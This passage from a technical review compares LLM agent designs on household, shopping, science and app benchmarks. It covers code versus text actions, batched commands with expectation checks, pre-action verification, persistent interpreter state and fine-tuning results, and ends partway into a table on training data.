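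In two of these failures, the model's code used a string test in place of a judgement. Python reported no error in either case because the code was valid, although it compared the wrong things. Liu and colleagues had added sub-calls to avoid this problem with fuzzy sub-tasks, but it recurred inside a sub-call when the model had no example to follow. With one sub-task missing from the example, the agent made 11 successful purchases in 50, the same number as with no child REPLs. REPL-Plan's gain on WebShop therefore seems to need both the sub-calls and an example that shows what the most important sub-call should do.

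### How deep to split a task

Yu and colleagues tested different limits on how many levels of unfinished functions ReCode could nest, using GPT-4o mini on the seen tasks of ScienceWorld. The average score rose with the limit to a peak of 43.2 at 8 levels, then fell. Limits between 6 and 12 worked best. They suggest that a low limit keeps the agent from breaking the task down enough, while a high one lets it break the task down too far.

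The curve is probably not very informative about household and shopping tasks, because ReCode's plans for those averaged four levels or fewer and would rarely have reached a limit of 6 or 12. A comparison with an agent that can't split tasks at all would show what ReCode's sub-calls contribute, but the test doesn't include one.

### Five text commands in one call

Zhu, Che and colleagues studied the number of commands per call without Python by comparing ReAct with an agent that issued up to five text commands per call and ran them all without using the replies. Both used the same harness and the same solved example. A third agent also issued up to five commands, but stopped early when a reply did not match the model's prediction.

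The table shows how many of ALFWorld's 134 unseen games each agent won. The figures in brackets are token use relative to ReAct with the same model, with input and output tokens weighted by price.

| Model | ReAct | Blind batch | Batch with expectation check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 107 | 99 (0.71) | 106 (0.70) |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 123 | 116 (0.53) | 123 (0.59) |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 127 | 121 (0.46) | 127 (0.65) |
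| Average success rate | 88.8% | 83.6% (0.57) | 88.6% (0.65) |

For any one model, a loss of six to eight games could be due to chance. But Zhu, Che and colleagues also ran the three agents on ScienceWorld and on EB-Habitat, a simulated household that the agent sees as images. With blind batches, the average reward fell from 89.4 to 82.6 on ScienceWorld and from 66.9 to 56.6 on EB-Habitat. Blind batches scored lower in all eight combinations of model and test, so the loss is not due to chance.

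The loss from blind batches varies a lot. On ScienceWorld, GPT-5.5 lost 1.4 points and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash lost 10.5, which suggests that a stronger model can plan five commands ahead with few mistakes. On EB-Habitat, blind batches lowered scores by 7 to 8 points on the basic tasks and 14 to 16 on the long ones, as one would expect if errors accumulate.

### How the expectation check works

The check adds one line of text to most commands that change something. It works as follows:

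1. The model writes up to five commands. After a command whose result it can predict, it also writes the reply it expects, such as "You pick up the watch 1 from the drawer 5."
2. The harness runs the command. A small language model turns the expected and the actual reply into two vectors, and the harness computes the cosine of the angle between them, which is close to 1 when the sentences mean nearly the same.
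3. If the cosine is above 0.6, the harness runs the next command. Otherwise it throws away the rest of the batch and calls the main model again with the latest reply.
4. Commands that gather information, such as going to a drawer and opening it, carry no expectation and always run. If a command that changes something comes after one of these in the same batch, the harness discards it, because the model wrote it without seeing what the search would find.

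ALFWorld's replies come from templates, which makes them easy to compare. The check made no mistakes on 300 pairs of replies that two graduate students labelled by hand. In EB-Habitat, where a model has to compare a sentence with an image, the check correctly judged 87% of the failed actions but only 65% of the successful ones.

The check removed almost all of the loss. Averaged over 28 combinations of model, test and planning method, the checked agents scored 0.05 points higher than agents that issued one command at a time, with a 95% interval from −0.34 to +0.43.

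In ALFWorld, 11% to 13% of all commands produced a reply that didn't match the expectation, which is slightly more than half of the commands that carried an expectation. If every command failed at that rate, independently of the others, only about half of all five-command batches would run without a fault ($0.88^5 \approx 0.53$). Blind batches still lost only five points, because agents can usually recover from a failed ALFWorld command. Recovery is harder in ScienceWorld. In one run, GPT-5.5 planned to fill a cup with water, add sugar and mix them. The water command failed, and the blind batch put the sugar into the empty cup anyway.

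### Where the batches save tokens

Where the saving comes from depends on whether the model reasons before it answers. The Qwen models do, and most of their saving came from producing fewer reasoning tokens. Qwen3.5-9B produced less than half as much output with checked batches as with ReAct, and this reduction accounts for about 90% of its cost saving.

When Zhu, Che and colleagues ran DeepSeek-V3.2 with reasoning switched off, having to write down its expectations more than doubled the model's output, from 0.11 to 0.24 million tokens. The saving came entirely from input, which fell from 5.52 to 3.31 million tokens. Prompt caching increased the relative saving for the Qwen models, but would probably reduce it for DeepSeek because caching makes input cheaper.

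Batches also save time. On one graphics processor, Qwen3.5-9B needed 7.2 hours for the 134 games with ReAct and 3.8 hours with checked batches.

Zhu, Che and colleagues then took the check apart, using DeepSeek-V3.2 on ALFWorld.

| Version | Success rate | Weighted tokens (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct, one command per call | 94.8% | 3.79 |
| Batch with expectation check | 94.8% | 2.45 |
| Expectations for searching commands as well | 94.8% | 3.96 |
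| No expectations; batch ends after the first command that changes something | 94.8% | 3.23 |
| Blind batch | 90.3% | 1.73 |

Checking every command used more tokens than not batching at all. A model can't predict what is in a drawer, so most searches presumably failed the check and triggered a new call. Without expectations, the agent won as many games as ReAct just by following the rule that it must look again after each command that changes something. Adding expectations reduced token use but didn't raise the success rate.

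### Why a blind batch is not a program

*As Expected?* also tests, in two comparisons, an agent that works more like code. It issues batches and stops when the environment reports a failure, much as the `do` function in the kitchen example does. With Qwen3.5-9B on ALFWorld, it won 118 games, against 116 for the blind batch and 123 for the expectation check. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on ScienceWorld, it scored 5.2 points lower than the expectation check. Stopping at reported failures apparently recovers only part of the loss, though the ALFWorld differences are too small to be sure.

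Zhu, Che and colleagues also ran AdaPlanner, the agent that writes one self-checking program per game, on ALFWorld with Qwen3.5-9B. It won fewer games than the checked batches and used more tokens. They gave it the same solved example as the other agents, rewritten as a program, and allowed six runs of its plan and 50 commands in total. Its assertions cover whole sub-goals, so it can detect a mistake several commands late. The result is weak evidence against code because it comes from one model on one test, with a prompt adapted by people other than AdaPlanner's developers.

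The results from these agents don't show what a conditional program can do. In one ALFWorld game, the checked agent was looking for a watch. Its first call sent it to drawer 4, opened the drawer, then did the same with drawer 5. Its second call took the watch from drawer 5. ReAct needed five calls for the same commands. If the watch had been in drawer 4, the first call would still have gone on to drawer 5, because a list of commands can't stop when a search succeeds. A Python loop can stop when it finds the watch, read the watch's number from the reply and pick it up, all in the same call.

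Searching twenty closed drawers takes 40 commands, which an agent can send as eight batches of five or write as a single loop. The expectation check can end a batch when a reply is surprising, but it can't use the reply to choose the next command. The five points that blind batches lost on ALFWorld are therefore a poor guide to what a program with tests in it would lose. None of these studies ran the right experiment, which would give the same model, in the same harness, a choice between a list of commands and a Python program.

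### Learning how many commands to issue

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *PACE*, trained a model to decide how many commands to run before looking again. They started from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open-weight model, and had it choose commands from a fixed list instead of writing text. At each decision, the agent planned eight commands, and a separate small output layer chose whether to run the first one, two, four or all eight. The harness then ran the chosen commands without showing the model any results in between. The model learned first from demonstrations and then by reinforcement learning, with a limit of nine decisions per ALFWorld game.

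Such a limit favours, by design, agents that issue several commands per decision. An agent that issues one command per decision can't finish the apple task, which takes ten commands. Li and colleagues also left out the pick-two games, where the model succeeded less than 10% of the time after learning from the demonstrations.

The trained agent won 57 (48.7%) of the remaining 117 unseen games. The researchers then made the same model use a fixed number of commands per decision, trying every number from one to eight. With the best fixed number, it won 45 games (38.5%). When the number was chosen at random from one, two, four and eight, it won 47, slightly more than with any fixed number.

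The 10-point gain over the best fixed length is only 1.6 times its standard error. However, the trained agent scored 3 to 16 points higher, with fewer decisions, in all seven settings Li and colleagues tried, including ScienceWorld and two kinds of puzzle. The fixed-length agents used a model trained with variable lengths, which probably handicaps them a little. Otherwise, the comparison isolates timing well, since the agents share the same weights and list of commands. It shows that the benefit of acting several times per call depends on knowing when to stop and look. Conditions in a program serve the same purpose.

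A model doesn't necessarily choose good batch lengths without training. When Li and colleagues only told GPT-5.6-Terra to choose its own batch length, it solved 57.8% of the games of Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, compared with 43.8% at the best constant length. On short ScienceWorld tasks, it did worse with free choice, at 46.3% against 58.2%. Zhu, Che and colleagues describe a related method, SPACE, in *Act More, Decide Less* (2026). With SPACE, the model learns where to end a batch from the boundaries of skills written as programs.

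### Trying to refute an action before taking it

The expectation check looks at a reply after the command has run, so it can't undo a purchase. Oh, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *Action Verification Through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents*, put the check before the action. Their agent writes Python in a persistent interpreter. Most of its programs in WebShop only read, by searching or by opening product pages, and these run immediately. When a program would select an option or buy something, the harness holds it back while the model goes through three steps:

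1. **Expect.** The model states what the program should achieve for the shopper.
2. **Suspect.** It lists up to five specific ways in which this could turn out false, each tied to a variable or a function argument in the program. The prompt suggests five kinds of fault: the wrong object, an incomplete set, a wrong value, something already present in the environment, and words of the task that the program ignores.
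3. **Test.** It runs further programs that may only read, and then marks each suspicion as confirmed, dismissed or impossible to settle in advance.

If the model confirms any suspicion, the harness blocks the program and the model writes another, which goes through the same steps. After three rewrites, the harness runs the last version regardless. The method is called BlackSwan, after Karl Popper's example that one black swan disproves the claim that all swans are white, which no number of white swans can prove.

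Oh and colleagues tested their agent with Qwen3.5-27B on all 500 WebShop test goals and on ALFWorld's unseen games. Their baseline, which they call ReAct, is the same agent without the three steps. It also writes Python in a persistent interpreter, so both agents have the same format and memory.

| Test | Without the check | With the check |
|---|---|---|
| WebShop, success rate | 38.1% | 50.8% |
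| WebShop, score | 55.4 | 72.8 |
| ALFWorld, success rate | 98.8% | 99.5% |

The 12.7-point gain on WebShop is about four times its standard error. The agents could take up to 50 steps per purchase instead of the usual 15 actions, so these figures aren't comparable with those from studies that kept the lower limit.

On WebShop, the model ran with reasoning switched off and had no solved example, while on ALFWorld it reasoned and had two solved games of the matching type. Part of the WebShop gain might therefore come simply from giving the model a chance to reason. Results from AppWorld, a test where agents operate nine simulated phone apps, make it less likely that this explains the whole gain. On its harder tasks, the check raised the completion rate from 48.0% to 81.5% without reasoning and from 58.4% to 84.7% with it.

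### ALFWorld's ceiling

The check barely improves results on ALFWorld because the plain agent already scores 98.8%, failing only one or two of the 134 games. If Oh and colleagues ran the set three times, as they did for their main AppWorld results, the percentages correspond to five failures in 402 games without the check and two with it. Even a perfect agent would have gained only 1.2 points, about the standard error of a single run.

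The unseen set can no longer rank good agents that use current models. In runs by Zhu, Che and colleagues, a text agent on DeepSeek-V3.2 won 132 of the 134 games, and 133 with their expectation check. The agent used Reflexion, a method that lets it replay failed games with notes on what went wrong. An experiment would need about 2,700 games per agent, 20 times as many as the set contains, to have an 80% chance of telling a true win rate of 98.8% from one of 99.5%.

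The plain agent, a code agent in an ordinary loop without sub-calls or a list of lessons from earlier games, completed 98.8% of the games. CodeAct, which works much the same way, completed 59.7% of the same games with DeepSeek-V3.1 in tests by Yu and colleagues. The two tests used different models and prompts. Oh and colleagues showed their agent two solved text games for the right task type, along with documentation for each command as a Python function. Their result supports the view that a poor fit between model and prompt lowered CodeAct's score, rather than anything about acting through code.

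Success rates near 97% on ALFWorld no longer help in choosing between two designs. The benchmark can still show differences in cost between agents, and it becomes hard again if the agent may make only a few model calls, as *PACE* showed with a 7-billion-parameter model.

### What still goes wrong in WebShop

WebShop leaves more room for improvement, and its score and success rate help show what the check repaired. Subtracting the success rate from the score leaves the credit earned by failed tasks. Failed tasks earned an average of 0.28 each without the check, when 61.9% of tasks failed, and 0.45 with it, when 49.2% failed.

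The average score of the remaining failures rose, which means that many purchases improved without becoming fully correct, or that the agent bought something where it had previously bought nothing. If the check had only turned near-misses into successes, the average should have fallen, because the worse failures would have been left. Either way, the same model could find and fix the mistakes behind about a fifth of the plain agent's failures by looking again before it acted, since the information was already in the shop and the agent had functions to read it.

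The three steps may not account for all of the gain, because the prompts for the check also include facts about the shop that the plain agent never sees. For instance, they include the facts that the product as bought may lack an option the shopper named and that every task was written for a product in the catalogue. Adding the same sentences to the plain agent's prompt would show how much of the gain could come from these facts alone.

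On AppWorld, Oh and colleagues separately varied two features of the check: whether the model looked for evidence against its action or evidence that the action was right, and whether it wrote down its doubts before testing them. The table gives completion rates on the harder tasks, without reasoning.

| | Doubts written down first | Doubts formed while testing |
|---|---|---|
| Looking for evidence against the action | 81.6% | 72.7% |
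| Looking for evidence in its favour | 76.0% | 72.6% |

Looking for counter-evidence made a difference only when the model had already committed to specific doubts, probably because doubts generated during the search tend to be easy to dismiss. No such breakdown exists for WebShop.

With checks this thorough, three of the four models completed 1.4 to 2.3 times as many of the harder AppWorld tasks, at 1.5 to 9.4 times the cost of the plain agent. The fourth, GLM-5.3-Flash, already completed 77.5% without them and gained only six points. The expectation check, by contrast, is meant to make batches safe and cheap. One agent could use both, with the expectation check for commands that are easy to repeat and the more thorough one for purchases.

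The agent still fails about half of the WebShop tasks after the check, while expert human shoppers in the original study failed about 40%. Some of the agent's failures may be unavoidable, because a page may not show the hidden attributes that determine the reward. In others, the model may misread the request the same way when it chooses a product and when it checks that choice.

In WebShop, an agent may also never open the right product. The similar error in AppWorld, never attempting a required change, was the most frequent one there for every agent, with or without a check. A check on proposed actions has trouble catching such errors because there is no proposed action to examine. In AppWorld, BlackSwan deals with this by checking what is still undone when the agent tries to finish, but in WebShop the purchase itself ends the task. Searching more widely should help with these failures.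 REPL-Plan's success rate rose by 15 points when it considered twenty products instead of three, about the same gain as from checking. The two changes address different mistakes, so an agent that did both might gain more than from either alone.

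## Experiments on keeping information in the interpreter instead of the prompt

None of the ablations of REPL-Plan, command batches or BlackSwan erased the interpreter's variables, so they don't measure what stored variables contribute. A direct test would restart the interpreter before every model call and change nothing else. May, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test in *Evaluating Agents Across Runtime Contracts*, but not on household or shopping tasks. Other groups have tested agents that move information out of the prompt and into an interpreter or a short written summary.

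### Erasing the variables after every call

In May and colleagues' main task, Opaque Knapsack, the agent fills a bag with the most valuable items it can find without exceeding a weight limit. There are 40 to 65 items. To learn an item's weight, value and class, the agent has to inspect it. Only four of the 26 classes are allowed, and the agent finds out which by trying to take things. A sensible agent therefore builds a table of records before it chooses, with a program like this:

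```python
records = {}
for item in json.loads(list_items()):
    records[item] = json.loads(inspect(item))
```

With a persistent interpreter, the next program can sort `records` and start taking items. After a reset, that program fails with a `NameError`, and the agent has to inspect everything again or copy the table from whatever it printed. The reset does not change the contents of the bag.

The researchers fine-tuned one copy of Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, on 1,000 solved runs recorded with a persistent interpreter, and another copy on runs of the same 1,000 problems recorded with a resetting one. Then they ran both copies with both kinds of interpreter on 25 new problems, allowing 40 model calls per problem. They also capped tool calls per program. A cap of 80 lets one program inspect every item, but a cap of 25 doesn't. The score is the value of the chosen items as a share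 of the best possible value.

| Trained with | Run with | Score, cap of 80 | Tokens, cap of 80 | Score, cap of 25 | Tokens, cap of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persistent | Persistent | 0.77 | 37,000 | 0.66 | 113,000 |
| Persistent | Resetting | 0.61 | 162,000 | 0.07 | 498,000 |
| Resetting | Persistent | 0.23 | 128,000 | 0.12 | 288,000 |
| Resetting | Resetting | 0.51 | 146,000 | 0.26 | 172,000 |

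With the cap of 80, the agent trained for persistence scored 0.15 lower when the interpreter reset (95% interval 0.00 to 0.32). It also used 4.4 times as many tokens, because it kept running into missing variables and redoing inspections. Under these conditions, storing variables mostly saved tokens.

With the cap of 25, the same agent scored almost nothing. Its program listed the items, inspected 24 of them and hit the cap. The reset then deleted the 24 records, and the next program started again from the top of the list. On average the agent made 681 inspections per problem but saw only 26 different items. In 23 of the 25 problems it used all 40 calls. The items it saw contained a selection worth 0.71 of the best possible value, so most of the loss came from choosing badly or not choosing at all. The gap also widened under the tighter cap when the researchers retrained the agents on Mistral-7B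 and Llama-3.1-8B.

Persistence alone may not explain the difference between the two agents that ran in the interpreter they had trained with (0.77 against 0.51). The runs recorded with a resetting interpreter are 2.3 times as long, and 117 of the 1,000 show signs of truncation to fit the training window, so the agent trained on them learned from poorer material. With the cap of 80, it did worse than the agent trained for a persistent interpreter even when both ran in a resetting one. The prompts also differ, since each tells the agent which kind of interpreter it has and shows matching examples.

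An agent also has to be able to use the memory. At both caps, the agent trained with resets did worse when its variables survived. In another experiment with the cap of 25, May and colleagues kept the variables whenever the cap cut a program off, but didn't tell the agent. The missing-variable errors after those cut-offs disappeared, yet the score rose only from 0.04 to 0.13, compared with 0.58 for the fully persistent version. When the harness also listed the surviving variables by name, the agent restarted its search after 31% of the cut-offs instead of 86%, but its score didn't change. The rest of the prompt still described a resetting interpreter, which may have confused it.

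Nobody seems to have run this test on ALFWorld. An agent searching a household builds a similar record of what each cabinet holds. Losing that record could do more harm than in Opaque Knapsack, because revisiting a cabinet uses up environment steps, while inspecting an item again doesn't use up the inspection budget. But the record is short enough to print, so persistence probably matters in ALFWorld mainly when an agent fails to print what it found.

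### A long input stored as a variable

Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, moved the input itself out of the prompt. Their harness stores the user's text in a variable in a persistent interpreter. The model's first prompt gives only the text's length, its opening and instructions for reading it. The model then writes code that prints slices, searches for words or splits the text up, and after each program it sees only a shortened version of what the program printed. The code can also start sub-calls inside a loop:

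```python
labels = []
for part in split_into_parts(text):
    labels.append(ask_model("Label each question by topic:\n" + part))
```

The results don't have to pass through the main model's context, and the program can count or combine them exactly. The final answer can also be a variable, so it can be longer than the model could write in one call.

All the tests are long-document tasks. One has multiple-choice questions about a code repository, and another has questions whose answers are scattered over 1,000 documents. OOLONG requires a judgement about nearly every line of a text, and OOLONG-Pairs requires judgements about nearly every pair of entries. The table gives the scores with GPT-5, which can read at most 272,000 tokens at once. The smaller GPT-5-mini handled the sub-calls.

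| Agent | Code repository (23,000 to 4.2 million tokens) | 1,000 documents (6 to 11 million) | OOLONG (131,000) | OOLONG-Pairs (32,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 alone | 24.0 | 0.0 | 44.0 | 0.1 |
| CodeAct with sub-calls, input in the prompt | 24.0 | 0.0 | 40.0 | 28.4 |
| Input in a variable, no sub-calls | 58.0 | 88.0 | 36.0 | 43.9 |
| Input in a variable, with sub-calls | 62.0 | 91.3 | 56.0 | 58.0 |

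In this comparison, CodeAct had an interpreter and sub-calls, but it received the input in its prompt and failed whenever the input didn't fit. On the two benchmarks with the longest inputs, almost all of the gain came from storing the input in a variable, and sub-calls added only three or four points. Sub-calls added 20 points on OOLONG and 14 on OOLONG-Pairs, which have shorter inputs. Both gains are rough estimates because OOLONG has 50 tasks and OOLONG-Pairs only 20.

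Qwen3-Coder, an open-weight model, gained less from sub-calls. They raised its score by about five points on each of the OOLONG tasks but lowered it by ten on the code repository task. Letting the sub-calls write code and start their own sub-calls often made Qwen3-Coder worse, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to its frequent syntax errors. GPT-5 made fewer of these errors, and its score on OOLONG-Pairs rose to 76.0 with three levels of sub-calls.

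Without sub-calls, Qwen3-Coder had to classify OOLONG's lines by keyword. REPL-Plan's model made the same kind of mistake on WebShop when it checked products for keywords instead of judging them. The OOLONG results therefore support using sub-calls for WebShop's fuzzy comparisons. The gain from storing the input in a variable is less likely to carry over to ALFWorld or WebShop, because a text agent's prompt there usually stays at a few thousand tokens.

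### Passing objects instead of text

*CaveAgent* (Ran, Wan and colleagues, 2026) uses the interpreter as the agent's main store of information. The harness places Python objects, such as a table of share prices, directly in the interpreter and lists only their names, types and descriptions in the prompt. The agent works on these objects with code. The harness can read the final answer from a variable, so the model doesn't have to print it. If a program prints too much, the harness returns an error with an instruction to summarise.

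The researchers tested versions of this design with parts removed on 30 tasks involving Apple and Google share prices. One version kept the persistent interpreter but could not pass objects in or out, which makes it much like CodeAct. Another called tools in JSON instead of writing code. The table gives success rates, with total tokens in brackets.

| Tasks | CaveAgent | No passing of objects | JSON tool calls |
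|---|---|---|---|
| Data queries | 100% (123,000) | 80% (250,000) | 80% (295,000) |
| Data analysis | 100% (116,000) | 100% (119,000) | 10% (1,337,000) |
| Charts | 90% (405,000) | 40% (1,001,000) | 30% (663,000) |

Both code versions keep their variables, so the gaps between them measure how much it hurts to pass large results through the prompt. They tied when the answer was short, as in the analysis tasks. Household and shopping tasks also end in a short command, so there is little to gain there from keeping large results out of the prompt. Ran and colleagues didn't compare a persistent interpreter with one that resets, which they list as future work.

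The CaveAgent paper includes a rough, indirect test of keeping information in the interpreter. It compares CaveAgent with an agent that had only a command line, on simulated smart-home, finance and shopping tasks. Each of the command-line agent's Python commands started with empty memory, so it had to save results to files and load them again. With DeepSeek-V3.2, the file-based agent succeeded 98% of the time and CaveAgent 100%. With Gemini 3 Pro, both reached 96%. Only Qwen3-Coder, in a 30-billion-parameter version, did much worse with files (62% against 83%).

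The file-based agent used 1.5 to 3.4 times as many tokens as CaveAgent. In the finance tasks with Gemini, where Ran and colleagues broke down the token use, the extra tokens came from the agent's instructions, and its conversation history was shorter than CaveAgent's. The model reread about 2,400 tokens of instructions at every call, many of them on saving and loading files, compared with 580 for CaveAgent. Prompt caching would make most of those tokens cheap. Each agent ran only once, so the comparison shows which agent used more tokens but is weak evidence of how many more.

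CaveAgent also did better than JSON tool calls in 11 of 12 comparisons on τ²-bench, a test in which the agent serves a simulated customer and changes orders or flight bookings. Gains on the retail tasks reached 13.5 points for Qwen3-Coder and 10.5 for Kimi K2. Four of the six differences on the airline tasks were small enough to be noise. These scores compare whole systems, so they don't show how much of the gain comes from stored variables.

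### When debugging fills the prompt

An interpreter keeps data out of the prompt, but writing code adds programs, error messages and failed repairs to it. Fei, Chen and colleagues (2026) call this context pollution in *CodeDelegator*. They ran ReAct and CodeAct with DeepSeek-V3.2 on the 50 airline tasks of τ²-bench. CodeAct's context grew to 15,700 tokens on average and ReAct's to 9,400, while their success rates were almost equal, at 59% and 60%. CodeAct did worse than ReAct on the easy tasks and better on the hard ones.

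On the easy and hard tasks, CodeAct's longer runs failed more often. That fits the idea of pollution, but an agent that is already failing also tends to run longer. The medium tasks showed no clear pattern.

CodeDelegator divides the work between two kinds of agent:

1. A delegator plans the task and never writes code. It describes one sub-task at a time, with the names and types of the variables it provides and of the results it expects back.
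2. A new coder receives that description, with an empty history and its own interpreter. It writes code, reads the errors and repairs the code, for up to 20 rounds.
3. The coder returns a status, the result as Python objects, a short summary and, after a failure, a brief diagnosis. The harness throws away everything else.
4. The delegator moves on, tries again with a clearer description or changes the plan.

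The results persist and the debugging doesn't. REPL-Plan's children keep their histories for later calls, whereas a coder never works on a second sub-task.

| Test | Model | ReAct | CodeAct | CodeDelegator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench, retail | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 79.6% | 70.2% | 82.0% |
| τ²-bench, airline | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 58.5% | 59.0% | 63.5% |
| τ²-bench, retail | GPT-5 | 78.7% | 75.0% | 80.9% |
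| τ²-bench, airline | GPT-5 | 57.0% | 56.5% | 62.0% |
| MCPMark | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25.8% | 26.4% | 38.4% |

On τ²-bench, CodeDelegator scored only two to five points above ReAct, so its improvement over CodeAct mostly made up for CodeAct's deficit against ReAct. Its 12-point gain over both baselines looks more substantial on MCPMark, whose 127 tasks involve files, GitHub, Notion, a web browser and a database. On the database tasks, however, ReAct scored highest, with 52.4% against 41.7% for CodeDelegator and 36.2% for CodeAct. Fei and colleagues suggest that a loop of database commands can fail halfway and leave the data inconsistent. Running a batch of actions before a purchase without checking the results in between carries the same risk.

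An ablation on MCPMark partly separates the effect of stored variables from the effect of fresh context. When the agents exchanged messages in ordinary language instead of typed objects, the score fell by 4.7 points. When a single agent did both the planning and the coding, but kept the list of sub-tasks and the managed variables, the score fell by 10.5 points to 27.9%, only 1.5 points above plain CodeAct. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from giving each sub-task a fresh context, and stored variables seem to contribute little on their own. The sample is small, and the 10.5-point drop is slightly less than two standard errors if each version ran once.

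The two studies got opposite results when they compared code with other ways of acting. With DeepSeek-V3.2 on the retail tasks, CaveAgent scored 4.7 points above JSON tool calls, while in the CodeDelegator study CodeAct scored 9.4 points below ReAct. Fei and colleagues had the model pass its program as a string inside a JSON call, which is similar to the setup in which several models garbled their line breaks in *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling*. They don't report whether their model made the same error.

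### A short state without any code

If most of the benefit comes from a shorter context, a text agent should be able to get it too. In *From History to State*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a text agent with a shorter prompt for ALFWorld and WebShop. It writes one text command per call, but instead of the growing history, its prompt contains the task, the current observation, the previous step and a few lines of state. In ALFWorld, these lines give the target object, its destination, whether the agent is holding the object and the places it has checked. In WebShop, they give the search, the product, the options chosen and those still missing. A program called the tracker updates the lines after each command without calling a model.

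Xie and colleagues also fine-tuned the model, Qwen3-8B, on successful runs and then with reinforcement learning, using a separate small set of added weights for each type of task. The table compares the result with two ReAct agents that use the same model without fine-tuning, on ALFWorld's unseen games and a smaller version of WebShop with 1,000 products.

| Agent | ALFWorld success | Tokens per game | WebShop success | Tokens per purchase task |
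|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct, full history | 46.3% | 34,145 | 3.8% | 46,531 |
| ReAct, last step only | 23.1% | 10,443 | 1.2% | 15,763 |
| Short state, with training | 89.6% | 2,851 | 76.8% | 3,353 |

Cutting the history down to the last step saved about 70% of the tokens in ALFWorld but halved the success rate. A shorter context doesn't help if it leaves out information the agent needs. The tracker restores that information in a few lines.

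Since training and the state arrived together in the last row, the table can't divide the credit between them. An ablation on WebShop can:

| Version on WebShop | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Untrained, current page only | 1.2% |
| Untrained, plus the previous step | 5.6% |
| Untrained, plus the state lines | 23.6% |
| Trained on successful runs, with the state lines | 62.2% |
| Trained with reinforcement learning as well | 76.8% |
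| The same training, without the state lines | 61.2% |

The state lines added 18 points before training and 15.6 points after it, and the agent wrote no code in either case. They do more than change the context length, though, because someone had to decide what the tracker should record, and a line listing the options still missing spares the agent some reasoning. When GPT-5.4 wrote the tracker and the training rewards instead, the agent succeeded on 65.8% of the tasks after the full training.

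The token savings also have several causes. In ALFWorld, the prompt shrank from about 1,320 tokens per call to 180, partly because the trained model no longer needed long instructions. The output shrank from 53 tokens per call to 7 because the trained model outputs commands without written reasoning. It also needed fewer steps, 15.9 on average instead of 21.8.

Even so, the text agent used about a twelfth as many tokens as full-history ReAct, while ReCode cost about a fifth as much as ReAct. The models and training differ too much to rank the two agents, but evidently an agent can save this much without code actions. Code can still reduce the number of model calls, since the text agent makes one for each of its 16 or so commands.

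A code agent can also build its own state. ReCode, for example, built a list of places to search, whereas Xie and colleagues needed a tracker for each environment.

### Notes in words or a model that runs

An agent can also store what it has learned about its environment as text or as a program. ARC-AGI-3 suits this comparison because its games come without instructions, so the agent has to learn by playing what each action does and how to win. An agent scores higher, up to 100, by completing levels in few actions compared with people playing the game for the first time.

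*Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (2026) describes an earlier agent that wrote a Python simulation of each game, checked it against what had happened so far, simplified it and planned with it. With GPT-5.5, the agent solved 15 of the 25 public games. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (Rodionov, 2026) compared four versions of a simpler agent to find out which of these steps mattered. The first only had to keep a written description of the game. The second also had to keep a runnable model, and the third received regular prompts to simplify that model. The fourth also had ready-made templates and programs that replayed every recorded action in the model and compared the predicted screen with the real one, cell by cell.

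| Model and reasoning effort | Written notes | Runnable model | With simplification | With replay check as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.2 | 33.5 | 30.6 | 39.2 |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 40.7 | 44.7 | 53.1 | 53.7 |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.9 | 51.2 | 58.4 | 65.6 |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 72.5 | 69.7 | 73.1 | 74.8 |

Requiring the agent to write a runnable model raised the score in one of the four settings and lowered it in the other three, once by almost eight points. The version with the replay check scored highest in all four, sometimes by very little, and used 1.8 to 3.3 times as many price-weighted tokens as the version with written notes. Each agent played each game once. In one game, with GPT-5.5 at the highest effort, the checked version scored 4.8 while two of the other versions scored above 90. A single run like that changes the average over 25 games by almost four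 points, as much as several of the gaps in the table.

The stronger GPT-5.6 Sol, at maximum effort, completed all 183 levels with written notes alone and scored 96.0. With the replay check, it scored 98.8 and used 3.4 times as many tokens. The games were public before OpenAI released this model, so it may have seen them in training.

All four versions could run Python, and the agents with written notes could write throwaway scripts. The experiment therefore tests whether an agent should maintain its knowledge as a program, not whether it should be able to write programs. ALFWorld's rules fit in a few lines of the prompt, so a runnable model of the house would probably help even less there.

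## Training studies: does the code format still help after the model has practised?

A mismatch between model and prompt probably explains several odd results with untrained agents, such as CodeAct's low ALFWorld scores with Gemini and DeepSeek. Training should remove much of this mismatch, because a model that has practised a format no longer has to learn it from instructions and one or two solved examples. If acting through code is better in general, and not just a format that some models handle well, a trained code agent should still beat a trained text agent.

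### Fine-tuning one small model on three formats

Yu and colleagues ran this comparison with Qwen2.5-7B. They fine-tuned a separate copy for each format (ReAct, CodeAct and ReCode) on the best 40% of DeepSeek-V3.1's runs in that format. Each model call in these runs became a training example, with the prompt (minus the solved examples) as input and DeepSeek's output as the target. The table gives average rewards after training, multiplied by 100.

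| Format | ALFWorld seen | ALFWorld unseen | ScienceWorld seen | ScienceWorld unseen | WebShop | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 90.0 | 90.3 | 60.3 | 54.6 | 42.6 | 67.6 |
| CodeAct | 86.4 | 88.1 | 37.3 | 33.6 | 33.5 | 55.8 |
| ReCode | 92.1 | 97.0 | 59.9 | 52.4 | 50.9 | 70.4 |

CodeAct did better than ReAct with this model on both ALFWorld and WebShop before training, but worse on both afterwards. On the unseen ALFWorld games, the trained ReAct agent won 121 of 134, CodeAct 118 and ReCode 130. The three-game gap between ReAct and CodeAct is too small to be meaningful, while ReCode's nine-game lead over ReAct is 2.3 times its standard error. On WebShop, CodeAct's score fell by four points with training, which could be chance with 200 tasks. ReCode's 17-point lead over CodeAct is too large to be chance.

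Writing programs therefore gave no advantage in itself once the model had practised both formats. ReCode still led on ALFWorld and WebShop, but its sub-calls and short prompts may explain that lead, rather than its use of Python.

The three sets of training data were very uneven, however.

| Benchmark | Measure | ReAct | CodeAct | ReCode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
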